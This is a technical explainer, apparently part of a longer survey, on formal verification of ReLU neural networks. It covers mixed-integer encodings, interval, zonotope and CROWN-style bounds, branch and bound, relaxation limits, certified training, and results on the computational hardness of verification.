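### Neurons as 0-or-1 variables

A second approach hands the on-off choices to a mixed-integer solver, as Sidrane and colleagues did for inverse models. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each neuron with four inequalities. Let s be the neuron's sum, t its output, and a a variable that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The verifier first works out limits l and u such that s always lies between them, with l below zero and u above it. The inequalities are:

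- t ≥ 0
- t ≥ s
- t ≤ u·a
- t ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force t to be 0, and the second requires s to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force t to equal s, and the first requires s to be at least 0. In both cases the remaining inequality holds automatically. If the limits show that s never changes sign, the neuron needs no 0-or-1 variable.

The solver starts by letting every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into one linear program. On the two-neuron network, where l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, this gives an upper limit of 3 for y. That is too high to prove y < 2.5, so the solver splits on the first neuron. With that neuron off, the limit is 2, which proves the bound for that case. With it on, the limit is still 3, so the solver splits on the second neuron. The limit is then 2 in both cases, which completes the proof.

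The solver needed five linear programs, one more than the plain case analysis, because the network is small. In a network with 40 other undecided neurons, settling the case where the first neuron is off would cover 2⁴⁰ patterns at once. Computing a limit and splitting only where it is too loose is called branch and bound.

Tjeng and colleagues measured exact robustness on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for ε = 0.1. For one classifier with 4,804 neurons, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the digits and proved the classifier robust on the rest, a certified accuracy of 95.62%. A strong gradient attack had found adversarial examples for only 4.11%, missing 27 digits. Checking a digit took 3.5 seconds on average.

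Proof time depends mainly on how many neurons could be either on or off within the ball. That classifier had an average of 121 such neurons per digit. A second classifier with the same layout but different training had 546, and its proofs took an average of 136 seconds per digit. The limits l and u also matter. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with cruder, symmetric ones, the average time for the first classifier rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes.

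Their largest network had 107,496 neurons and classified small colour photographs. The solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the pictures, but this network had been trained to be easy to verify, and it misclassified 73% of the unchanged pictures. On networks small enough for Reluplex, the method found the closest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex did.

The same encoding can count regions, as Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) showed in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, because each combination of 0-or-1 values that satisfies the inequalities corresponds to a pattern that occurs. Plate and colleagues found that reducing the number of regions speeds up related problems. In trained networks that model chemical processes, they merged neurons that behaved alike and made neurons that almost never switched stay on or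 off permanently. Optimising a fuel plant with these networks took 40% to 50% less time, and the solutions were within 1% of the original. In verification, however, a proof about the adjusted network does not apply to the original.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, still uses mixed-integer programming for small networks. Plate and colleagues write that even the best solvers can handle only fairly small networks with a few hidden layers, partly because the limits l and u can widen exponentially from layer to layer.

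### Smooth activation functions

The case analysis works for any activation function made of straight pieces, including the maximum of several numbers, which many image classifiers compute. It fails for smooth functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. A tanh network curves everywhere, so it has no linear regions, and no finite list of linear programs describes it exactly.

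A verifier can still enclose the curve between straight lines. Between z = 0 and z = 1, tanh lies above the line joining its endpoints by at most 0.082. Splitting this range in half and drawing a line for each part reduces the largest gap to 0.023. A bound that allows for the gap holds for the true network, and further splits make it tighter. The number of cases stays finite and depends on how many splits the verifier makes.

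Katz and colleagues describe an early method for S-shaped functions that replaced the curve with straight pieces and refined them whenever the solver returned a false counterexample. It handled at most 20 hidden neurons. Current verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, apply branch and bound to smooth functions by splitting the range of a neuron's weighted sum instead of its on-off state.

A property can stay undecided if the output of a tanh network just touches the permitted limit, because the gap between the tanh curve and the lines may never become small enough. The same problem arises when halving grid cells. With ReLU neurons, a linear program finds the exact maximum in each region, so this case can be decided too, provided the solver's arithmetic is exact.

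## How can the output be bounded over a whole set of inputs at once?

A verifier can enclose all the inputs in a simple shape, such as a box, and calculate a second shape that must contain everything the first layer can produce from them. Repeating this for each layer gives a shape that contains every possible output of the network. If every point in the final shape satisfies the property being checked, the property holds for the whole input set, and the verifier doesn't need to list any linear regions. If some points violate the property, the answer is "unknown", because those points may not be real outputs. Researchers call a description that contains all the true values, and possibly some impossible ones, a relaxation.

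### Intervals

Interval bound propagation uses boxes, so it records only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. For the two-neuron network on the square from −1 to 1, it puts y between 0 and 4, the same estimate as before, which is too loose to prove that y < 2.5.

Programs usually store an interval as a centre and a radius. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer's weighted sums. The new centre is what the layer computes from the old centres. The new radius is the sum of the old radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU never falls as its input rises, so the program applies it to both ends of the interval. The calculation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, even when the input set is a perturbation ball in 784 dimensions.

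Intervals take little computation because they don't account for neurons sharing inputs. If x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, x1 + x2 reaches 2 only at (1, 1) and x1 − x2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1). No input gives both, but the two stored ranges don't exclude that combination.

The error can grow with every layer. Suppose each layer of a deeper network replaces (x1, x2) with (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), and the biases are large enough to keep every neuron on. Apart from constants, two such layers double both values, so after ten layers an input radius of 1 becomes 2⁵ = 32. The interval radius doubles in every layer and reaches 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is 32 times too wide.

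### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a formula in shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. In the two-neuron network, x1 and x2 can serve as these variables. Adding the formulas x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 gives 2·x1, because x2 cancels. With such cancellations, the computed radius for the ten-layer network is the correct 32.

Only undecided neurons, which could be either on or off within the input set, cause errors. A zonotope encloses such a neuron in a sloping band. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1, so it equals z/2 + 1/2 + e/2 for some e between −1 and 1. The verifier adds e as a new variable. With e1 and e2 for the two neurons, the output is

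y = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2,

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is better than the 4 from intervals, but the lower limit is worse, since y is never negative.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through the same network for inputs between 0 and 1. The first neuron is always on for these inputs, so only the second adds a variable. The paper uses a band twice as wide as necessary and gets an output range of 0 to 3. The narrowest band gives 0 to 2.5, and the true range is 0 to 2.

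Athavale and colleagues mainly study global robustness, which compares a network's outputs on any two similar inputs. In the two-neuron network, if two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, their outputs differ by at most 0.2. Bounding each output separately gives a range of −1 to 3 for both, which shows only that they differ by at most 4. To get a tighter bound, Athavale and colleagues pass an extra zonotope through the network to track the difference itself. They verified networks with up to 500 ReLU neurons this way, while the previous best method for this property had handled 15.

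### Linear bounds

A zonotope's band has the same slope above and below. Using separate lines often gives tighter limits. If z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the lowest straight line above max(0, z) is u(z − l)/(u − l). Below it, the line αz works for any slope α from 0 to 1. For the two neurons, l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1 and

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

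This still does not prove y < 2.5. The lower line with slope 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which picks the bounding lines separately for each neuron and also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh. DeepPoly, developed at about the same time, is mathematically identical. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) report in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that both outperform methods that give the upper and lower lines equal slopes.

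CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. Suppose the two-neuron network feeds a third neuron, w = max(0, y − 1). CROWN finds an upper limit for w as follows:

1. It finds the range of y − 1 by treating that sum as if it were the output. The limits on y above give −1 to 2.
2. It draws the upper line for this range, which gives w ≤ 2y/3.
3. It substitutes the upper line for y, which gives w ≤ 2(x1 + 2)/3.
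4. It takes the largest value over the square, at x1 = 1, which gives w ≤ 2.

Interval bounds give w ≤ 3, but the true maximum is 1. CROWN keeps a formula in the inputs until the last step, so terms from different neurons can cancel. When a neuron has a negative weight, the upper bound on the output uses that neuron's lower line instead of its upper line.

Every undecided neuron needs its own l and u, so CROWN repeats the backward calculation for each layer. These ranges affect every later step, so if step 1 had used the interval range, −1 to 3, the final limit would have been 2.25 instead of 2.

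### Tuning the lines

The slope α of the lower line is a free choice, and any value from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit. Suppose the verifier wants to show that y − x1 is never negative on the square. With slopes α1 and α2 for the two neurons,

y − x1 ≥ (α1 + α2 − 1)·x1 + (α1 − α2)·x2.

The lower limit is −1 if both slopes are 0 or both are 1. If both are 1/2, the right-hand side is zero everywhere, which proves the property.

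CROWN sets each slope by a simple rule, usually to 0 or 1. α-CROWN, from *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), instead adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps, much as developers train a network's weights. The program can stop at any point and still have a valid limit, because a poor slope only makes the limit looser.

If the ranges l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same limit as a linear program that describes each undecided neuron by three inequalities. Xu and colleagues also tune the slopes used to find the ranges, which can give tighter limits than the linear program. Their calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

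### Branch and bound

When a limit is too loose, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that many earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, fit this scheme. The procedure is:

1. Put the whole input set on a list of open pieces.
2. Take a piece from the list and compute a limit on the output over it.
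3. If the limit proves the property there, discard the piece.
4. Otherwise, look for a counterexample in the piece. If one turns up, stop and report "violated".
5. If none turns up, split the piece in two and put both parts on the list.
6. Repeat from step 2. When the list is empty, report "holds".

For y < 2.5 on the square, the splits are the same ones that the mixed-integer solver made. The upper line z/2 + 1, used wherever a neuron is still undecided, gives a formula for each limit:

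| Piece | Limit on y | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | x1 + 2 ≤ 3 | split on the first neuron |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3 | split on the second neuron |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 ≤ 2 | proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 ≤ 2 | proved |

Three pieces prove the property, compared with four in the full case analysis.

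The order of the splits matters because a well-chosen split can settle a piece that would otherwise break into thousands. Bunel and colleagues quickly estimate how much splitting each undecided neuron would improve the limit, and split the one with the highest estimate. A later rule, Filtered Smart Branching, tries out a few of the best candidates and keeps the one that improves the limit most. Researchers are still looking for better rules, as in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026).

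### Making the splits count

Splitting a neuron removes its relaxation error and restricts which inputs belong to each piece. A linear program can include this restriction as one more inequality. CROWN leaves it out and takes the maximum over the whole original box, so a verifier that uses only CROWN may never finish.

The network with the tent shows the problem. Its largest output on the square is 2.95, so the property y′ < 3 is true. Suppose the verifier has switched on both original neurons and the neuron that starts at x1 = 0.96, and switched off the neurons that start at 0.94 and 0.95. This piece contains no inputs, because x1 cannot be both at most 0.94 and at least 0.96. But the formula for the output is 2·x1 + 100(x1 − 0.96) = 102·x1 − 96, which reaches 6 at x1 = 1. No neuron is left to split, so the verifier cannot lower this bound by splitting further.

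Xu and colleagues dealt with such cases by calling a linear program only when it was needed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for it. In this piece, 0.94 − x1 is never negative, so adding β(0.94 − x1) to the output, for any β of at least 0, still gives a valid upper limit. With β = 102, the limit is

102·x1 − 96 + 102(0.94 − x1) = −0.12,

which settles the piece. The program tunes the β values by gradient steps together with the α slopes, and again every permitted value gives a valid limit.

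Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound was up to 1,000 times faster with β-CROWN than with linear programs. The current α,β-CROWN verifier combines both kinds of tuning. Ladner and colleagues describe its other components, including cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation.

### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

A verifier can also split the input set itself, for example by cutting the range of one input in half. This shortens the range of every neuron that depends on that input, so the lines fit better. In the two-neuron network, cutting the range of x1 at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes:

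| Range of x1 | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 |

All three limits are below 2.5, so three boxes are enough here too. But halving inputs can never prove y ≤ 2, because the second neuron is undecided in every box around (1, 1), however small, and its upper line raises the limit slightly above 2. The three pieces from splitting neurons do prove y ≤ 2.

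The number of inputs usually decides whether splitting inputs or splitting neurons is better. The aircraft networks have five inputs, so halving every input range once gives 32 boxes. Doing the same for a ball around a 784-pixel picture gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, and halving only one pixel's range barely changes the limits. Splitting neurons avoids this problem, because the verifier often needs to split only some of the undecided ones. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore uses only neuron splits.

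Input splitting does have one advantage, which *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) points out: it works with any activation function.

### Discarding inputs already proved safe

A bound that fails to prove a property over the whole input set may still prove it for part of the set. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) uses this to shrink the input set before splitting it further.

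The zonotope formula for the two-neuron network was y = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2. A counterexample needs y ≥ 2.5. The two error variables contribute at most 1 in total, so any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can discard the other three quarters of the square. On the remaining strip, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper line becomes 0.8(z + 0.5). This gives y ≤ 0.8(2·x1 + 1) ≤ 2.4, which proves the property in two passes without any splits.

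The title refers to the shape of a zonotope, which is the shadow, or projection, of a cube with one dimension for each variable. As the zonotope moves through the network, the shadow changes shape and undecided neurons add dimensions to the cube, but the variables that describe the input stay the same. Any condition on the output therefore translates into a condition on the inputs, once the verifier allows for the worst case of the error variables. Koller and colleagues repeat this translation several times on each piece.

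The verifier can also use the same formula to look for counterexamples. It sets each variable to −1 or 1, whichever pushes the output further towards the unsafe side, and runs the network on the corresponding input. On a set of sentence classifiers, this found 647 counterexamples within 50 iterations, compared with 257 for a standard gradient attack.

Koller and colleagues measured the effect of shrinking on the aircraft networks and the sentence classifiers, using a laptop:

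| | Aircraft networks | Sentence classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of pieces, without shrinking | 1,611 | 4,402 |
| Average number of pieces, with shrinking | 652 | 1,529 |
| Longest running time, without shrinking | 32.5 s | 19.9 s |
| Longest running time, with shrinking | 15.1 s | 12.4 s |

Shrinking takes extra time on every piece, so the running time fell less than the number of pieces did. Shrinking also raised the share of solved problems from 80.8% to 89.2% on the sentence classifiers, while the share stayed at 99.5% on the aircraft networks.

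*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to linear bounds, and its method is now part of α,β-CROWN. Because y ≤ x1 + 2, inputs with x1 < 0.5 are safe, the same cut as before. The method also uses neuron splits to cut the input box. If a split requires a neuron to be on, for example, the verifier can discard all inputs for which the neuron's upper line is negative.

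After shrinking the box, the verifier has to update every neuron's range. Verifiers usually keep the ranges they computed at the start, because recomputing them is slow. For one network with about 6,200 neurons in three layers, a full recalculation could take ten seconds per piece. Zhou and colleagues keep the old linear formulas and find only their largest and smallest values over the smaller box, which takes 0.3 seconds. Their more thorough version applies the cuts directly when bounding each neuron.

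The thorough version of clipping reduced the number of pieces from 142 million to 5.3 million on one set of control problems, but the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another benchmark, it halved the number of pieces but took almost twice as long. The largest gains came on hard problems. For a neural network controlling a simulated drone, α,β-CROWN without clipping failed to finish a stability proof in three days, while the thorough version finished in about 22 hours.

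### What relaxations cannot do

Better lines cannot lower the limit for the two-neuron network below 3. At the input (1, 0), both sums equal 1, and the tightest relaxation of a single ReLU on the range −2 to 2 allows an output of up to 1.5. If the verifier treats the neurons separately, both can reach 1.5 at once, for a total of 3.

Salman and colleagues proved that a large family of methods, which seemed to work in different ways, can do no better than the tightest relaxation of each neuron on its own. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and used more than 22 years of processor time to compute it for classifiers of digits and small photographs. The result was only slightly better than what a fast existing method had found. The smallest change that made an attack succeed was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest change that the relaxation could prove safe. Part of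 such a gap arises because attacks can miss counterexamples, but a large gap also remained where an exact solver had found the true answer.

One way past the barrier is to bound a neuron using its separate inputs instead of their sum, as in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020). On the square, max(0, x1 + x2) is at most 1 + x2, because x1 is at most 1 and 1 + x2 is never negative. Similarly, max(0, x1 − x2) is at most 1 − x2. Adding these bounds gives y ≤ 2 without any splitting.

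Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked whether a different network for the same function could avoid the problem. They proved that every ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs has some box on which even the best relaxation of each single ReLU gives inexact bounds. For example, the network x2 + max(0, x1 − x2) computes this function. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the relaxation gives an upper limit of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The function itself is easy to bound because it never falls when an input rises, so its maximum on any box is where both inputs are largest.

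Multi-neuron relaxations describe several neurons together, and they handle this function exactly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that these relaxations have limits too. In one example, the first layer of a network has two outputs, u1 and u2. The possible pairs include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not (1, 1), which lies halfway between them. The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which is at least 1 for every possible pair.

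A convex shape that contains two points also contains the line segment between them, so any convex relaxation of the first layer includes (1, 1), where the result is 0. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower limit above 0. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 raises the error to 1,000. Relaxing several layers together does not solve the problem in general, because someone can separate the two parts of the network with layers that leave their inputs unchanged. Mao and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large for any method that relaxes a fixed fraction of the layers together, if that fraction is below one. They checked their proofs in Lean.

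Splitting the problem into pieces makes the bounds exact again. Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, branch and bound with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than with single-neuron relaxations, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer. But the strongest relaxation takes a lot of computation for each piece, so a verifier can still be faster with looser limits. They also state that all existing branch-and-bound verifiers use single-neuron relaxations, but the 2022 method that splits only neurons already included multi-neuron constraints.

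### Training networks that are easy to bound

Developers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight, which is called certified training. For each training picture, the program computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation ball, then adjusts the weights to raise that bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how to compute the bound with intervals. This method bounds the differences between scores directly, so that errors shared by two scores can cancel.

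Certified training usually reduces accuracy on unchanged pictures. Every weight widens the intervals by its absolute value, even if its effect would cancel against another weight's in a real run. Training for narrow intervals therefore discourages large weights and functions that depend on cancellation. Baader and colleagues write that this severely reduces ordinary accuracy. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified, for example, has a 73% error rate.

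Training with intervals has consistently produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations, even though intervals give looser bounds. Baader and colleagues cite work that attributes this to the optimisation. The interval bound changes smoothly as the weights change, whereas bounds from tighter relaxations can jump or respond erratically, which makes the gradient a poor guide for adjusting the weights.

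According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), recent methods combine interval limits with adversarial training, which trains the network on examples found by attacks. The interval limits of the resulting networks can be too loose to prove much, so developers verify the networks afterwards with branch and bound and tighter limits. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations, because for every continuous piecewise linear function there is a network that computes it and for which these relaxations give exact limits. They have not tested whether gradient descent would find such networks.

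## Can any method avoid the exponential cost?

Probably no method can avoid the exponential cost for every network. A method that quickly settled every property of every ReLU network would also quickly solve thousands of other problems, in logic, scheduling and circuit design, for which nobody knows a fast method. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The theorems behind this answer are about the hardest networks, so a method could still be fast on many others.

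### Turning a logic formula into a network

The standard hard problem is 3-SAT, which is to decide whether a formula's variables can each be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. A clause lists three conditions on the variables, and at least one must hold. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and every known method takes exponential time on the worst formulas.

Katz and colleagues showed that a ReLU network can encode any such formula. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or B or not C" becomes

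1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c))) = 1 − max(0, c − a − b).

The clause is false only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and the result is then 0. For the other seven choices, c − a − b is at most 0, so the result is 1. The results for all m clauses add up to m exactly when every clause is satisfied.

But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, which can make a formula appear satisfiable when it isn't. No truth value satisfies both "A or A or A" and "not A or not A or not A", yet at a = 0.5 both clauses give 1. The 2017 proof included extra neurons meant to exclude such inputs. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that these neurons exclude nothing. They repaired the proof using |x − ½|, which two ReLU neurons can compute and which, for x from 0 to 1, equals ½ only at 0 and 1.

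Their simplest version needs one hidden layer and one output. For n variables and m clauses it has 2n + m neurons and computes the sum of all the |x − ½| terms, minus a penalty for each clause. For the single clause above, that is

y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − max(0, c − a − b).

The output is 1.5 at the seven satisfying corners of the cube, 0.5 at (0, 0, 1), and below 1.5 everywhere else. In general, y reaches n/2 exactly when the formula has a solution. So any method that can check whether y < n/2 for all inputs between 0 and 1 can also decide whether the formula has a solution.

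Sälzer and Lange also showed that verification stays hard even if every weight and bias is either zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. The extended version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), covers networks in which every hidden neuron is a ReLU.

### What NP-completeness implies

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here "yes" means that a counterexample exists. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that the earlier proof gave no limit on how many digits a counterexample might need, so they used an activation pattern as the certificate instead of the counterexample itself. The pattern takes one bit per neuron, and a linear program then finds a counterexample with that pattern if there is one.

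Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for verifying these networks would therefore prove that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is false.

The answer "holds" is harder to confirm, because no short certificate for it is known in general. If NP differs from coNP, as researchers also expect, some true properties have no short proof in any proof system. For those properties, just writing down a proof would take a verifier a very long time.

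NP-completeness does not give the exact rate of growth, since a method taking 2^√n steps would be consistent with it. It also describes only the hardest networks of each size. The networks in the proof have one input for every variable in the formula, so the result does not show whether a large network with only five inputs, like the aircraft networks, is easier to check.

### Large networks with few inputs

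Suppose one method takes 2ᵈ × N² steps for a network of size N with d inputs, and another takes Nᵈ. With five inputs and N = 1,000, the first takes 32 million steps and the second 10¹⁵. Doubling the network multiplies the first cost by 4 and the second by 32. Both costs are polynomial in N for any fixed d, but in the second the exponent of N grows with d. Researchers call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has a method of the first kind, whose cost is a fixed power of N times a factor that depends only on the parameter (here d).

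Researchers show that a problem probably has no such method by translating a known hard problem into it while keeping the parameter small. One known hard problem is to choose one person from each of k teams so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. Trying every combination takes about nᵏ steps for teams of n people. Problems at least as hard as this one are called W[1]-hard, and W[1] is the lowest in a series of classes that researchers believe get steadily harder.

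The Exponential Time Hypothesis makes the expectation more precise. Under this hypothesis, every method for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, with an exponent that grows at least in proportion to the number of variables. If this is true, the exponent for the team problem must also grow in proportion to k.

Froese and colleagues applied these ideas to verification. Their upper limit comes from listing the linear regions one layer at a time. In a network of width n (at most n neurons per hidden layer), the first layer's boundaries cut the input space into at most about nᵈ pieces, and each later hidden layer cuts every existing piece into at most about nᵈ smaller pieces. A network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and therefore at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. Solving one small linear program for each region and output condition then decides whether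 the property holds.

For the lower limit, they translated the team problem into a network with one hidden layer and one input per team. Each person gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of people have the same sum. With three teams of two, the numbers could be 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. The network adds up two kinds of term:

- For each person, a narrow tent of height 1 where their team's input equals their number.
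- For each pair of people from different teams who know each other, a ridge of height 1 where the two teams' inputs add up to the pair's sum.

If persons 1, 8 and 13 all know each other, the input (1, 8, 13) lies on three tents and three ridges, and the output is 6. If 8 and 13 don't know each other, there is no ridge at 21, and the output for the same input is 5. Froese and colleagues prove that the output exceeds 5 somewhere only if some three people all know each other. Each tent or ridge takes three ReLU neurons, so the network stays small.

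A verifier whose exponent grew more slowly than linearly in d would therefore solve the team problem faster than the hypothesis allows. This limit holds for any fixed number of layers, two or more, and each added layer also places the problem in a higher class of the W hierarchy. So listing the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

This limits how far analysis can improve on brute force. The number of cases to check grows exponentially with d for both a grid of inputs and regions, but the base is the number of neurons for regions, while for a grid it is the number of steps along each input, which depends on how steep the network is. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons has at most 2.4 million regions, compared with 10⁴⁸ combinations of 32-bit inputs. But if the hypothesis holds, no analysis can remove d from the exponent for every network.

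### One input and many layers

Froese and colleagues proved that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, if the number of layers is unlimited. Their proof encodes k whole numbers as the digits of that input. The first layers extract the digits one by one, and the remaining layers evaluate a formula on them.

Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons in each hidden layer. They write the truth values as digits in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 0.453125. The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap between codes in which the network's output can change gradually. Ordinary binary digits would leave no gap, because the numbers starting with 0 and those starting with 1 meet at one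 half, and a ReLU network's output cannot jump there. Part of the network computes a function that is zero only extremely close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes for n variables, which prevents other inputs from passing as solutions.

With one neuron per layer, verification takes polynomial time, because the output can only rise or only fall as the input increases. It is still not known whether networks with two or three neurons per layer can also be verified in polynomial time.

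These results assume that the input can have as many bits as the construction needs. A formula with 100 variables needs 200 bits. If a network reads a single 32-bit number, a tester can run it on every possible input, however hard the network is to analyse.

### Computing the Lipschitz constant

A grid proves a property only if the tester has a valid limit on the network's slope. A loose limit is easy to calculate from the weights, but a grid based on a tight one would need far fewer runs. Virmaux and Scaman proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that the tightest valid limit, called the Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard to compute exactly, even for a network with one hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an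 estimate within a factor much smaller than d, the number of input variables.

Both proofs allow positive and negative weights, so researchers hoped that input-convex networks would be easier. In these networks, the weights after the first layer are never negative, which makes the output a convex, bowl-shaped function. One example is y = max(0, x1 + x2) + max(0, x1 − x2), whose two neurons have the weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). For Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant of such a network is the length of the longest sum of any subset of its weight vectors. Here the possible sums are (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0), so the constant is 2.

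With n neurons there are 2ⁿ selections, but geometry reduces the number worth checking to about nᵈ⁻¹. In August 2026, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*) and Das, Froese and colleagues (*Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*) independently proved that this problem is also W[1]-hard. An automated AI pipeline also produced a proof of this. Das and colleagues show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent must grow in proportion to d, so checking the nᵈ⁻¹ candidates is nearly optimal.

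The answer depends on how distance is measured. When distance means the largest change in any coordinate, as in a perturbation ball, Froese and colleagues compute the constant of an input-convex network with d inputs by solving 2ᵈ linear programs. Five inputs take 32 programs, however large the network is, so this case is fixed-parameter tractable. A picture with 784 pixels would still take 2⁷⁸⁴ programs.

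Accepting an approximate answer helps up to a point. Froese and colleagues cite a random-sampling method for the Euclidean problem whose running time grows like (1 + 2/τ)ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs and τ is the permitted relative error. For five inputs, this factor is about 4 million at an error of 10% and 3 × 10¹¹ at 1%. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that no deterministic method can have a running time that is polynomial in 1/τ with a power that does not depend on d, unless W[1]-hard problems are tractable.

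### Adding noise to the weights

The networks in these proofs have very precise weights, and a trained network's weights are never so neatly arranged. This suggests that the hard cases might vanish after a slight random change. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs can take exponential time on specially designed problems, but Spielman and Teng showed that it takes polynomial time on average once small random noise is added to the numbers in the problem.

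*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proved that no such guarantee exists for verification. The proof uses a network with one hidden layer and four neurons per clause, whose largest output is exactly one third of the maximum number of clauses that a single choice of truth values can satisfy. For a formula with 1,000 clauses, the largest output is 333.3 if some choice satisfies every clause, and at most 300 if every choice breaks at least 100. Håstad proved in 2001 that telling these two kinds of formula apart is NP-hard.

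Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. In this example, the limit for the property is 316.7, halfway between the two cases and 16.7 from each. The noise shifts the output by less than 9 on average, even at the worst input, and the chance that it changes the correct answer is below 10⁻⁵⁴. A verifier that was exact and fast on average for every network with this noise added would therefore give a fast randomised method for all problems in NP.

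The noise has to be small compared with the weights, and it is added to worst-case networks. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The result does rule out one possible explanation for why verifiers often succeed, which is that hard cases depend on exact coincidences among the weights.

### Networks that are easy to verify

For input-convex networks, the difficulty depends on whether the property sets a lower or an upper limit on the output. Proving a lower limit takes polynomial time, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. In the two-neuron network, a single linear program proves that y is never negative. Proving an upper limit is hard in general. Soltanalian gives the example of a network that adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over every link in a graph. With inputs between 0 and 1, its maximum is the largest number of links that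 can run between two groups when the graph's nodes are divided between them. Finding that number is NP-hard.

Besides their polynomial bound for one hidden layer, Ferlez and Shoukry proved a similar result for two-level lattice networks. Such a network computes N linear functions of the input. It then takes the smallest value in each of several groups of these functions and outputs the largest of those minima. For a fixed number of inputs, verification time is polynomial in the size of the network, but the power is high. For d inputs and one output, the number of linear programs in their bound grows as N^(2d+3). With five inputs, doubling N multiplies that number by 8,192.

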